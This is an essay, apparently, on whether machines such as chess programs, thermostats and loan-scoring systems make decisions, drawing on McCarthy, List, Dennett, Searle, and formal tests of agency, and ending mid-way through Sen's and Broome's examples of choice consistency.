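McCarthy proposes an experiment on apes that relies on the same idea. An ape moves a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and lands with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in one of two ways, so there are $2^6 = 64$ arrangements. If the ape trains on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it reasonable to conclude that it predicts the bounces. Success would be good evidence but not proof, because the ape might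 instead have found a short rule that covers all 64.

McCarthy suspects that almost no animals would pass this test. In his view, a frog that flicks out its tongue at a fly is reacting to the fly, not comparing a future with the fly to a future without it. Some human actions would fail too. McCarthy observes that practice often serves to replace comparison with an automatic response, because comparing is slow. A grandmaster who plays an opening from memory is like the lookup table for those few moves, and Moor's driver in heavy traffic may be as well.

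### What a machine can do but won't

Greedy John's alternatives are entries in a model of the world, and a model can include an act that its owner cannot perform. In an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000) defines what a deterministic machine can do without relying on the machine's own model.

He pictures the world as a network of components that send signals to one another. To find out what one component can bring about, an engineer disconnects its outgoing wires and feeds signals into the network at that point. The component can bring about a result if some sequence of signals would produce it, whether or not the component would actually have sent that sequence.

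McCarthy's worked example has three components. The second holds a number that starts at 0. At each step the number grows by the signal from the first component plus twice the signal from the third. At the first step the first component sends 2 and the third sends 0, so the number rises to 2. It never falls, so it will never be 1.

Suppose the engineer disconnects the first component and sends a 1 in its place. The number becomes $0 + 1 + 0 = 1$. So the first component can make the number 1, but it won't. If the engineer disconnects the third component instead and sends some whole number $x$, the result is $0 + 2 + 2x$, which is at least 2. So the third component cannot make the number 1. The network is deterministic throughout, but what a component won't do still differs from what it can't do, and the third premise of the objection conflates the two.

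The answer depends on where the engineer cuts, which McCarthy illustrates by replacing the component with a person. If the cut is at the joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If it is at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If it is just behind an imagined "organ of will" that sends orders to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the president's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. Moving the cut further inward eventually leads to a sense of "can" in which people can do only what they actually do. McCarthy regards that sense as superfluous, and thinks there is no single best place to cut. The third premise depends on this innermost sense, so a critic has to explain why it should apply to deciding when hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

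### Is "could have" more than "the search considered it"?

The AI researcher David McAllester offered a simpler definition in a reply in Computational Complexity's *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). He suggests that saying the computer could move a pawn to king four means that the move is a legal option for it. On this view, a person who has two options and has not yet decided is in the same situation as a chess computer that has not finished its calculation. One reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it has the "option" of going in various directions and "chooses" one because of how someone threw it.

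The rock is a fair objection to defining free will as having options. The objection doesn't apply to McCarthy's theory, because nothing in the rock represents the directions or compares them. But two faulty machines show why we shouldn't conclude from this that an option is simply whatever a search considers.

In the first case, the author of a chess program forgot to include castling. Castling is legal, and an engineer could produce it by cutting the program's output wires and sending the right signals through them. But the program will never castle, because it never compares castling with other moves. In the second case, a robot's search ranks lifting a crate above every other option it considers, but the robot cannot lift the crate because its arm has jammed.

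An act therefore has to meet two conditions to be an option for a program. The program must include the act in its comparison, and it must be built and situated so that it would perform the act if the act ranked highest. For a working chess program, every legal move meets both conditions. So "it could have moved the knight" means that the program considered the move and would have made it if it had scored higher.

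An opponent of compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both exist, will object that the score was not higher and, given the code and the input, could not have been. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006) explains Dennett's reply, which uses the example of a short putt that the philosopher J. L. Austin missed. If determinism is true, Austin misses in every world exactly like the actual one just before the stroke. But Dennett thinks one should look at worlds that differ in small ways, and in some of those the ball goes in. He adds that a steamship now travelling at 20 knots can do 25, which nobody would accept if "can" required every condition to stay exactly as it is.

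Steward replies that this gives Dennett at best a heavily qualified conclusion. Several futures are possible in the broad sense but only one in the narrow sense, and people who worry about determinism have the narrow sense in mind. Her criticism is fair when applied to free will. But the claim that a program selects among options is more modest, and the broad sense is the ordinary one for such claims. We already use it for the steamship, so a critic who insists on the narrow sense for chess programs is holding them to a stricter standard.

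### List: alternatives at the level of the agent

Christian List, who with Dietrich defended mentalism in economics, does not want to rest free will on an "if" either. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, complains that conditional readings of "could have acted otherwise" water the notion down, and he holds out for real forks in the road. He thinks that a deterministic system can have them. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his account to machines, with three conditions that are necessary and together sufficient:

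- Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: those states are what make the difference to its actions.

Two counterfactual statements define the third condition. In List's example, someone raises an arm to vote yes in a committee. The intention to vote yes controls the action if the arm would not have gone up without it, and would still have gone up with it in other similar circumstances. If a few of the person's neurons had fired differently while the intention stayed the same, the arm would still have gone up, so the exact state of the neurons did not make the difference. For a machine, the equivalent test is whether its actions vary with its goals and representations or only with low-level details of the computation.

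For the second condition, List argues that explanations of choice presuppose alternatives. To explain why people voted for a party, a political scientist assumes that they had several parties to choose from, evaluated them in light of what they wanted, and picked one on that basis. The last two assumptions make no sense without the first. Decision-theoretic explanations of a machine have the same form. List adds that people usually want to know why something happened *rather than* something else, for example why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping.

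That addition helps him less than the main argument. Engineers also ask why a bridge collapsed rather than stayed up, and no one thinks the bridge had a choice. The appeal to evaluation does presuppose options, but an explanation can presuppose something false and still predict well. List answers that explanatory success is evidence for what the explanation presupposes, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He departs here from Dennett, who sometimes treats being well described as an agent as all there is to being one.

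To reconcile these alternatives with deterministic code, List distinguishes a fine-grained micro-level of description, which covers binary operations, from a coarser macro-level, which covers beliefs, goals and actions. Something is possible at a level if it is compatible with the system's state *as described at that level*. Many micro-states can underlie one macro-state, so several continuations may be compatible with the macro-state even though each micro-state allows only one. Mapping Ignorance's *Why emergent levels will not save free will (& 2)* (2019), a critical discussion, quotes his toy model, in which coarse-grained histories branch while the fine-grained histories beneath them do not.

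An example would be a chess program that breaks ties with calculated random numbers. Suppose two moves tie for the highest score. The position and scores are consistent with either move, but the full contents of the computer's memory, which include the number that will generate the next "random" digit, allow only one.

The branching in this example appears because the coarse description leaves out whatever determines the outcome, and this bothers List's critics. The same is true of a coin toss or next week's weather, so branching cannot be enough for choice, and the account also needs its condition of intentional agency. Several philosophers think it fails even with this condition. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, find List's model formally consistent but philosophically inadequate. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, follows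 List's own suggestion for how to refute him and offers a probabilistic model meant to show that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of the agent.

A further difficulty arises when a single move has the highest score, say 0.4. The program always plays the highest-scoring move, so if the scores belong to the macro-state, only that move is possible at the macro-level too. List does not think that settled preferences remove a person's options. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he insists that he could order wine. He likewise holds that Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other, could have done otherwise, but not without abandoning his values.

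This is plausible for people partly because they sometimes act against what they most value, whereas a working chess program never plays against its scores. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, names weakness of will as the one aspect of human free will that robots can probably do without. List could leave the scores out of the macro-state, and then every legal move would be open, but these alternatives would look much like the conditional ones, with an "if", that he wanted to avoid.

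### Two verdicts on the chess program

McCarthy ascribes a little free will to chess programs because they go through possible moves and score them. List does not. He grants that decision theory can describe a chess program, but one can also describe it as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to the next. This second description mentions no agency or choice. Similarly, one can credit a thermostat with a "belief" that the room is too cold and a "desire" for 20 degrees, or one can describe it as a mechanical switch. List attributes free will only where the description in terms of choice is clearly superior, so he attributes it to neither machine.

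McCarthy and List disagree partly because McCarthy asks what happens inside the program, while List asks which explanation of it is best. This difference also makes List the more permissive of the two about animals. List counts fast, instinctive evaluation as a way of considering options and thinks it plausible that great apes have free will. McCarthy excludes anything that reacts directly to its situation, and therefore most of what animals do.

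McCarthy has the better case on the chess program, and a footnote of List's shows why. A programmer can write out the rule that takes each tic-tac-toe position to the next as a table. No one can do this for chess, so the only practical way to state the rule is to say that it picks the move that maximises the program's objective function. List concedes that someone might argue that this has not really eliminated the format of choice, and it seems to have eliminated only the word "choice". His treatment works much better for the thermostat, where the rule fits in one line and includes no comparison of results.

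Under List's test, whether a system has free will also depends on the abilities of whoever is explaining it. He would extend free will to an AI system that was too complex to explain, in practice, without referring to intentions. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who can work out a chess program's next move from its electronics. Martians who could do this with people would, by List's test, have no reason to credit people with choices. List can reply that explanations are only evidence, and that people's choices would be just as real if Martians didn't need to mention them. But then something about people makes it true that they choose, and it is reasonable to look for the corresponding fact inside a program, as McCarthy does.

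### Would the objection abolish human decisions too?

The philosopher John Maier starts from decision theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*. He argues that an agent has free will if it encounters situations in which it has several options and makes effective choices in them. This description must be true of the agent as well as useful for modelling it. He thinks a marionette or a drone can be usefully modelled this way, though neither is an agent. His evidence is that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, appears to have various moves available, consider them and choose one, just as a human player does. A video game character may also seem to have many options when its programmer has given it only one. But Maier finds the arguments against AI free will unconvincing and tentatively concludes that the appearances are accurate.

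A game program's appearance of choice is weak evidence that it chooses, because the tic-tac-toe table appears to choose too. AlphaZero's public design is better evidence, since it shows that the program searches possible continuations, guided by a neural network's estimates of how good they are. Maier relies more on a contrast with the pocket calculator, which is not free to answer anything but 8 when asked for 4 + 4, whereas AlphaZero learned its play and may respond differently to the same opening. Neither point is about alternatives. A network that labels photographs has also learned its task, but it need not compare possible acts. If AlphaZero's varied responses come from calculated random numbers, its code and stored data still determine each move.

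Maier's reply to the complaint that AI is "programmed" is more persuasive. He argues that if the word covers a trained network, it probably also covers people, whose brains process information in ways they cannot inspect. The objection at the start of this section also applies to people. With a person's brain, memories and surroundings in place of the code, stored data and input, it implies that people never decide anything if the physical world is deterministic. Maier points out that whether the world is deterministic is an open question, because quantum mechanics has deterministic interpretations. A critic who uses the objection therefore cannot know whether people make decisions until physics settles that question.

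Some sceptics about free will accept the result and say that people's choices are an illusion. This position is consistent, but it cannot support a charge of anthropomorphism, which requires people to have something that machines lack. If nobody decides, "the program decided" is false for the same reason as "the judge decided", and saying it does not credit the program with a human characteristic.

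One can also deny free will and keep choice, because a demanding definition of free will need not bring an equally demanding definition of decision. The computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, define free will as the ability to violate physics, which rules it out for every animal and machine. They then define the *exercise* of free will as choosing, from two or more options, the one believed to have the greatest utility, and say that a deterministic machine of their design could do this. They stress that computation takes time, and that until the machine finishes, it knows it will take the option it judges best but not which option that is. Not knowing what one will do is different from being able to do several things, so this explains why a decider feels free more than it shows that the options are real.

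Steward sets a stricter condition than any of these writers. List reports that in later work she argues that agency itself requires some form of indeterminism. On Maier's account of her view, a dolphin settles which route it takes, whereas outside forces settle the path of a rolling rock. Combined with the claim that the world is not deterministic, her view would allow the critic to conclude that people and dolphins decide but deterministic programs don't. The original objection did not support that conclusion.

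Steward's view depends on a claim about physics, and the Geiger counter example is a problem for it too. If a chess program is connected to a Geiger counter, nothing fixes its future in advance, yet few people would say that the connection made it a decider. So indeterminism can be at most one of the things that Steward's agents need. They must also settle the outcome themselves, and a defender of machine decisions can ask why comparing the moves and playing the best one does not count as settling it.

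## Does a thermostat decide, or a cell?

Critics of the technical sense say that it proves too much. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees, which can turn a heater on or leave it off, and give it a utility that falls as the room's temperature $T$ moves away from the setting:

$$u(T) = -|T - 20|$$

Suppose ten minutes of heating warms the room by one degree and ten minutes without heating cools it by one. At 17 degrees, heating gives 18 degrees and a utility of −2, while not heating gives 16 degrees and a utility of −4, so heating is better. At 23 degrees, by the same calculation, not heating is better. The two acts tie at exactly 20 degrees, which is where the thermostat switches. The thermostat therefore always maximises its utility, and if that makes it a decider, the float valve in a toilet cistern is one too.

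A utility function that falls with the distance between the room's temperature and the dial setting fits the thermostat's behaviour perfectly. It doesn't explain that behaviour, though, because anyone who can write the function down has already read the dial and knows when the heater will come on. Other functions also fit equally well, since squaring the distance would produce the same switches.

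A defender can reply that the technical sense requires a ranking, and the thermostat contains none. Like the threshold robot in the kitchen, it only compares a reading with a number. The objection therefore applies only to those who treat a utility function as a summary of what a thing does. But this reply depends on seeing how the thing works inside, which is harder with a trained network or a living cell than with a thermostat. In those cases one has to judge from behaviour or experiments whether talk of goals and choices is justified, and much of the argument about how to do that has been about thermostats.

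### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) defends ascribing beliefs to thermostats. He calls such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, on when it is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He credits it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

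McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats in order to study them, and that he defends doing so partly as a provocation. But he found it useful in his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Words like "believed" and "tried" distinguish a false reading from a failed action, and someone looking for the fault needs to know which occurred.

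McCarthy's rules limit which things can be said to have beliefs. When two ascriptions explain a thing's behavior equally well, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs, so he ascribes none to a stone. Complexity isn't enough to justify ascribing beliefs. He finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, though they are more complex than thermostats.

McCarthy also proposes in the paper a test for deliberate action, which is closer to deciding. Under this test, an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If the setting on the dial counts as an intention, the thermostat passes, because at 17 degrees a setting of 15 would have kept the heater off. McCarthy's later account of choice is stricter because it requires comparing alternatives. By his standards, a thermostat can therefore have beliefs and a goal without choosing anything.

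The philosopher John Searle thought that the thermostat discredited the whole approach. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he ridiculed the idea that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the sense that we and our children do. Real beliefs, he wrote, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He thought people say that a door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of their own purposes, and that they mean it metaphorically. If McCarthy were right, Searle argued, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

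Searle openly asserts, without argument, that thermostats have no beliefs. He treats this as a fact from which the study of the mind begins, so he counts any theory that denies it as false. His list of what real beliefs are like is also demanding. It mentions superstition, which presumably plays no part in a dog's belief that dinner is coming, yet he finds it natural to ascribe mental states to dogs.

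McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant to include telephones and light switches. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful, he argued, only where it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system. For example, if an adult tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", the child can work out that the furnace will go off. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

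The comparison is a good one, but it concedes part of Searle's point. A number system is useful because of its larger numbers. If a thermostat has beliefs only in the way that 0 is a number, that is no evidence that more complicated machines share anything important with people.

### What the ascription has to earn

Dennett accepts thermostats too, but he asks what one gains by the ascription. In *True Believers* (1981), he holds that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways the intentional stance reliably predicts. He tests this on the lectern in his lecture room. Someone who credited it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and a desire to stay there, would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put and the beliefs were tailored to fit. The thermostat's utility function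 has the same defect, since it is also fitted to behaviour we already know.

Dennett uses a phone call to illustrate a prediction that does prove useful. A listener hears Mrs Gardner ask her caller whether he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up some wine. The listener can predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A being who could calculate the path of every particle would reach the same prediction only after working out, among much else, how the car would avoid a collision five miles away. Dennett argues that such a being would still miss something real if it did not see the pattern that made the listener's prediction easy.

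The thermostat has very little of this. Dennett calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. It doesn't even have beliefs about heat in particular, because the same mechanism, attached to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. As engineers add more, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and more likely to detect a change in its surroundings and respond suitably.

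Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should have excluded the thermostat instead of treating it as a poor but genuine case. Bennett proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unites pieces of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single stimulus and a single movement cover everything it does, so there is no need to mention a desire for food. The thermostat is like this animal. Another animal gets food by many different movements, set off by many different sights and smells. These have in common only that each tends to bring it food, so one may say that it wants food.

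A possible answer comes from McCarthy, who observed that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and that the beliefs he ascribes to them vary less across the class than the mechanisms do. Those beliefs unify the class in a way, but so does the rule "it closes a switch when the room is colder than the setting". Bennett's condition requires variety in what one thing does, which is harder to capture with a single rule. Bennett accepts that this makes it a matter of degree, and adds that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

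Computer scientists have had similar trouble with the word "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) credits Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings with the first discussion of AI agency as a spectrum, in 1995. Even then, they complained that nobody had produced a definition everyone accepted. Their weak notion of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment and initiative in pursuit of goals. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. On a generous reading, a thermostat meets most of the weak notion's requirements, but it has nothing like an obligation, so neither notion helps much with the systems in between.

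### Two explanations in competition

Some researchers have tried to replace these judgements with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining a sequence of actions. A "device" is a rule that takes inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly does what best achieves it. Each kind of explanation comes in many versions, and the method averages over them to find how probable each kind makes the observed behaviour. If the agent models give the behaviour probability $M_g$ and the device models give it $M_d$, and neither kind starts out as the favourite, Bayes' rule gives

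$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depended only on the triangle's last move and what was in the square in front of it. In the agent models, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. The odds below follow from the probabilities Orseau and colleagues report.

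| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A rule that only reacts to the next square would be unlikely to reach it.

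The result also depends on which models the observer allows. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the agent models all kept one goal throughout, the device explanation won easily. When Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally change goals, the agent explanation won by an even larger margin. They accept this dependence and call their definition relative.

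They leave the thermostat on the "knife edge", following Dennett, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They judge the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go, very differently. The network proposes moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the position. But "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than the enormous list of weights needed to describe the network as a mechanism.

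McCarthy would object that a system which only reacts does not choose, however well it plays. A huge table of good chess moves, if anyone could build one, would also be much easier to describe by its goal than by its contents. The method therefore measures which description of a system works better, and a system can do well on it without comparing anything. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations may give better evidence of whether the system does compare. A forum post about Dennett, *grokking the intentional stance*, observes that a model of beliefs and goals should mirror the processes that actually cause the behaviour if it is to keep predicting well in new circumstances.

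### Rewiring the heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose testing for agency by intervening on a system rather than only observing it. They define agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition. It stops the water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

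Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. The two chances change places, and the mouse does better by trying to go left. A mouse that learns about the ice over repeated trials and starts aiming left is adapting to what its actions do, so its choice of direction counts as a decision.

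A thermostat fails this test. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change. They conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone is not.

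They treat most learning systems the same way. Suppose the kitchen robot that learned by reward had trained with a leaky bowl. It would have lost reward whenever it used the bowl and would have come to favour the saucer. If the bowl starts leaking only after engineers have stopped the training and frozen the robot's policy, the robot's behaviour doesn't change. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. This comes close to Hill's principle that a program implements decisions made elsewhere, in this case in a training run.

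The test depends on the system finding out about the change, and it is hard to say whether a program that searches does so. A human player who is told that the rules of chess have changed will choose different moves. A chess program will too, if an engineer enters the new rules in the part of the program that predicts what each move leads to. The result of the test depends on whether this counts as informing the program or rebuilding it. "Informing" seems the better word, because the engineer changes only the program's account of the rules, and the search then finds the new moves. The thermostat, like the threshold robot, has no such account to correct, so an engineer would have to work out the new response and reverse the switch.

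Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. If a model left out the direction the mouse chose and recorded only where it ended up, the method would label the mouse's position as the decision. The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one common design for a learning program, an "actor" selects actions using the predictions of a "critic" about their rewards. The method finds two agents with different goals in a detailed model of this program, but only one in a coarser model. Both models are accurate, so the method can establish that something in a system adapts to consequences without settling which part of the system "decides".

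### Cells and neurons

Biologists also argue about the verb "decide". They describe stem cells as deciding what kind of cell to become, and neurons as deciding which way a pattern of dots is moving. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts all living organisms, including bacteria, as agents, but under a definition it calls very weak. It adds that the claim is less controversial for more highly organised creatures.

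A bacterium such as *E. coli* tends to move towards food by a simple mechanism. It swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles, each of which points it in a new, random direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. If the food became poisonous, the bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, although over many generations natural selection might favour bacteria that did not. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, natural selection would then play the same role for the bacterium as the designers do for the thermostat.

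The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject most of this vocabulary. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they hold that verbs such as "decide" apply only to whole persons or animals. Someone who says that a neuron or a brain decides commits what they call the mereological fallacy, ascribing to a part something that only the whole can do. When a woman emigrates, her liver goes with her but does not itself emigrate. We tell that someone has decided from what the whole creature does, such as hesitating, turning back or giving reasons.

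The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends the opposite view in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). She holds that such verbs apply literally wherever the scientific model does. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model, for example, to explain how quickly and accurately people choose between two answers. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches the threshold for one of the answers. Researchers have fitted the same model to fruit flies choosing between odours. If it explains what people do when they decide, Figdor can say that the flies decide too, in the same sense of the word.

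The charge of confusing parts with wholes does not apply to machines in general, because a robot or a thermostat is not part of a person. It may apply to saying that one layer of a neural network decided, but not to saying that the robot did. Bennett and Hacker's other claim, that the verb belongs only to persons and animals, would exclude machines. This claim has some force for the ordinary sense of "decide", since machines do not own or answer for their reasons. But it cannot settle whether a technical sense applies to them, because scientists may give a word a second meaning as long as they do not draw conclusions that depend on the first.

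Figdor's argument carries over better to machines, since nothing in it depends on being alive, but without a restriction it would count the thermostat as deciding. The temperature in McCarthy's room also drifts, with some noise, until it reaches a threshold a degree from the setting, and then the thermostat acts. An equation much like the psychologists' would fit that temperature, but their interpretation of it would not. They treat the accumulating quantity as evidence about which of two answers is right, so that a decider who waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes. Someone who applies the model to a cell or a machine has to show that this interpretation also holds there, and that the model predicts something a simple stimulus-response rule would not.

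## Who supplies the options and the values?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone set it to 20. Programs that compare options also get their aims from people, and critics of the technical sense can base an objection on this. Before a machine can select the best available act, somebody has to use normative judgement to settle which acts count as options, which differences between possible outcomes matter, and how those outcomes rank. On this view, people who say that the machine decided are passing off somebody's judgements as the result of a neutral calculation.

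This objection applies equally to a program that gets its random numbers from a Geiger counter, since someone still had to set the program's goal. It therefore doesn't rely on determinism, as Hill's thesis that a program implements decisions made elsewhere does.

### The applicant at 20 per cent

Suppose that a lender gains 1 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 5 from a loan that ends in default. Refusing an application brings neither gain nor loss. If an applicant has a probability $p$ of defaulting, the expected result of approval is

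$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 5 = 1 - 6p$$

This is above zero when $p$ is below 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. A program that maximises expected utility will therefore refuse an applicant whose probability of default is 20 per cent, because approval would lose 0.2 on average.

If a default costs the lender 3 instead of 5, the expected result of approval is $1 - 4p$ and the threshold rises to 1/4. Approving the same applicant now brings an average gain of 0.2, so the program grants the loan, although it has no new information about this person. The lender may have found a cheaper way to recover bad debts, or its managers may mind defaults less than before.

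The ratio of loss to gain is only one of the human choices behind the refusal:

- Target: someone had to define default. It could mean one missed payment or three months of arrears, in the first year or at any time, and each definition gives the same applicant a different probability.
- Data: someone chose the records from which the program learned and the facts about applicants that it may use. Only people who received loans have repayment histories, so the lender's earlier refusals limit what the program can learn.
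- Action set: someone restricted the program to approving or refusing.
- Cost ratio: someone judged a default to be five times as bad as a repayment is good.
- Value of a refusal: someone set it at zero, which leaves out what a refusal costs the applicant.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain that people choose a measurable target they consider a good stand-in for their goal, and accuracy in predicting that target then largely determines how much each fact about a person counts. Institutions often settle for a target on which they already have data. Police forces, for example, use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, many of which nobody observes. Default is also a stand-in if the lender wants profit, since a borrower who repays early never defaults but may earn the lender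 very little.

Adding an option can help the applicant as much as lowering the cost ratio. Suppose a default on the ordinary loan still costs 5, but the lender introduces a loan with a guarantor. This loan gains only 0.8, because of the extra paperwork, and loses only 2.2 on a default, because the guarantor covers most of the debt. Its expected result is $0.8(1-p) - 2.2p = 0.8 - 3p$. For the applicant with a 20 per cent chance of default, that is 0.2, which is better than 0 for refusal and −0.2 for the ordinary loan. The original program refused this applicant partly because nobody had included such a loan among its options.

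The value of zero for refusal is easier to overlook. If the lender counted a loss of 1 whenever it turned away someone who would have repaid, refusal would have an expected result of $-(1-p)$. Approval would then be better whenever $p$ was below 2/7, or about 28.6 per cent, and the applicant would get an ordinary loan even at the original cost ratio.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something beyond the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. He called the idea that the choices alone are enough "essentially confused". If he is right, even checking a machine's choices for consistency requires a standard from outside those choices.

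His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote at length, is about a guest at a dinner table. One apple is left in the basket, and she politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If $x$ is taking nothing, $y$ and $z$ are the apples, and $C$ gives the choice from each menu, then

$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\} \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}$$

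Nothing seems wrong with the guest's choices, but they break a standard consistency condition that Sen himself had formulated in 1971. Under that condition, someone who picks $y$ from the longer menu should still pick it from the shorter one, because the only change is the loss of an option she didn't take.

Suppose the log of a serving robot contains the same two choices. An engineer who has only the log cannot tell whether the robot is following a rule of good manners or has a fault. She needs to know what the robot's designers wanted it to do before she can call the choices inconsistent.

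In another of Sen's examples, the menu gives the chooser information. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by separating what a person chooses from what the person cares about. "Tea" is one option with two possible outcomes, tea in a house where people take cocaine and tea in a house where they don't. If the utilities are, for illustration, 2 for the first outcome, 10 for the second and 5 for staying at home, and there is a 0.9 chance that the house is free of drugs, accepting has an expected utility of $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$. Once the host has offered cocaine, that falls to 2. The choices are now consistent, but a program whose designer had entered a single outcome called "tea" could not have made them for this reason.

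In the apple example, Bossert and Suzumura propose adding the norm to the theory as a list of forbidden pairs, each with a menu and an option that one may not take from it. The rule against taking the last apple forbids $y$ on the menu $\{x, y\}$. A choice then counts as rational if it is permitted and at least as good as every other permitted option. The guest's choice is rational by this definition because, with one apple left, she may only take nothing.

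This reply helps the defender, because it means a program can follow norms of this kind. But someone has to write the list, and Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what goes into it, though they say they don't regard every possible list as desirable. An engineer who wrote the list after reading the robot's log could forbid everything the robot hadn't done, and then any behaviour would count as rational.

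### Maurice and the mountains

The philosopher John Broome found the same danger in the way people describe outcomes. His argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991) concerns a man called Maurice. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out the case. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular and so violate transitivity, though his explanation makes some sense.

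The usual remedy is to split staying at home into two outcomes, because it involves cowardice only if Maurice has turned down the mountains. He can then rank all four outcomes in a single order, with home without cowardice at the top, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

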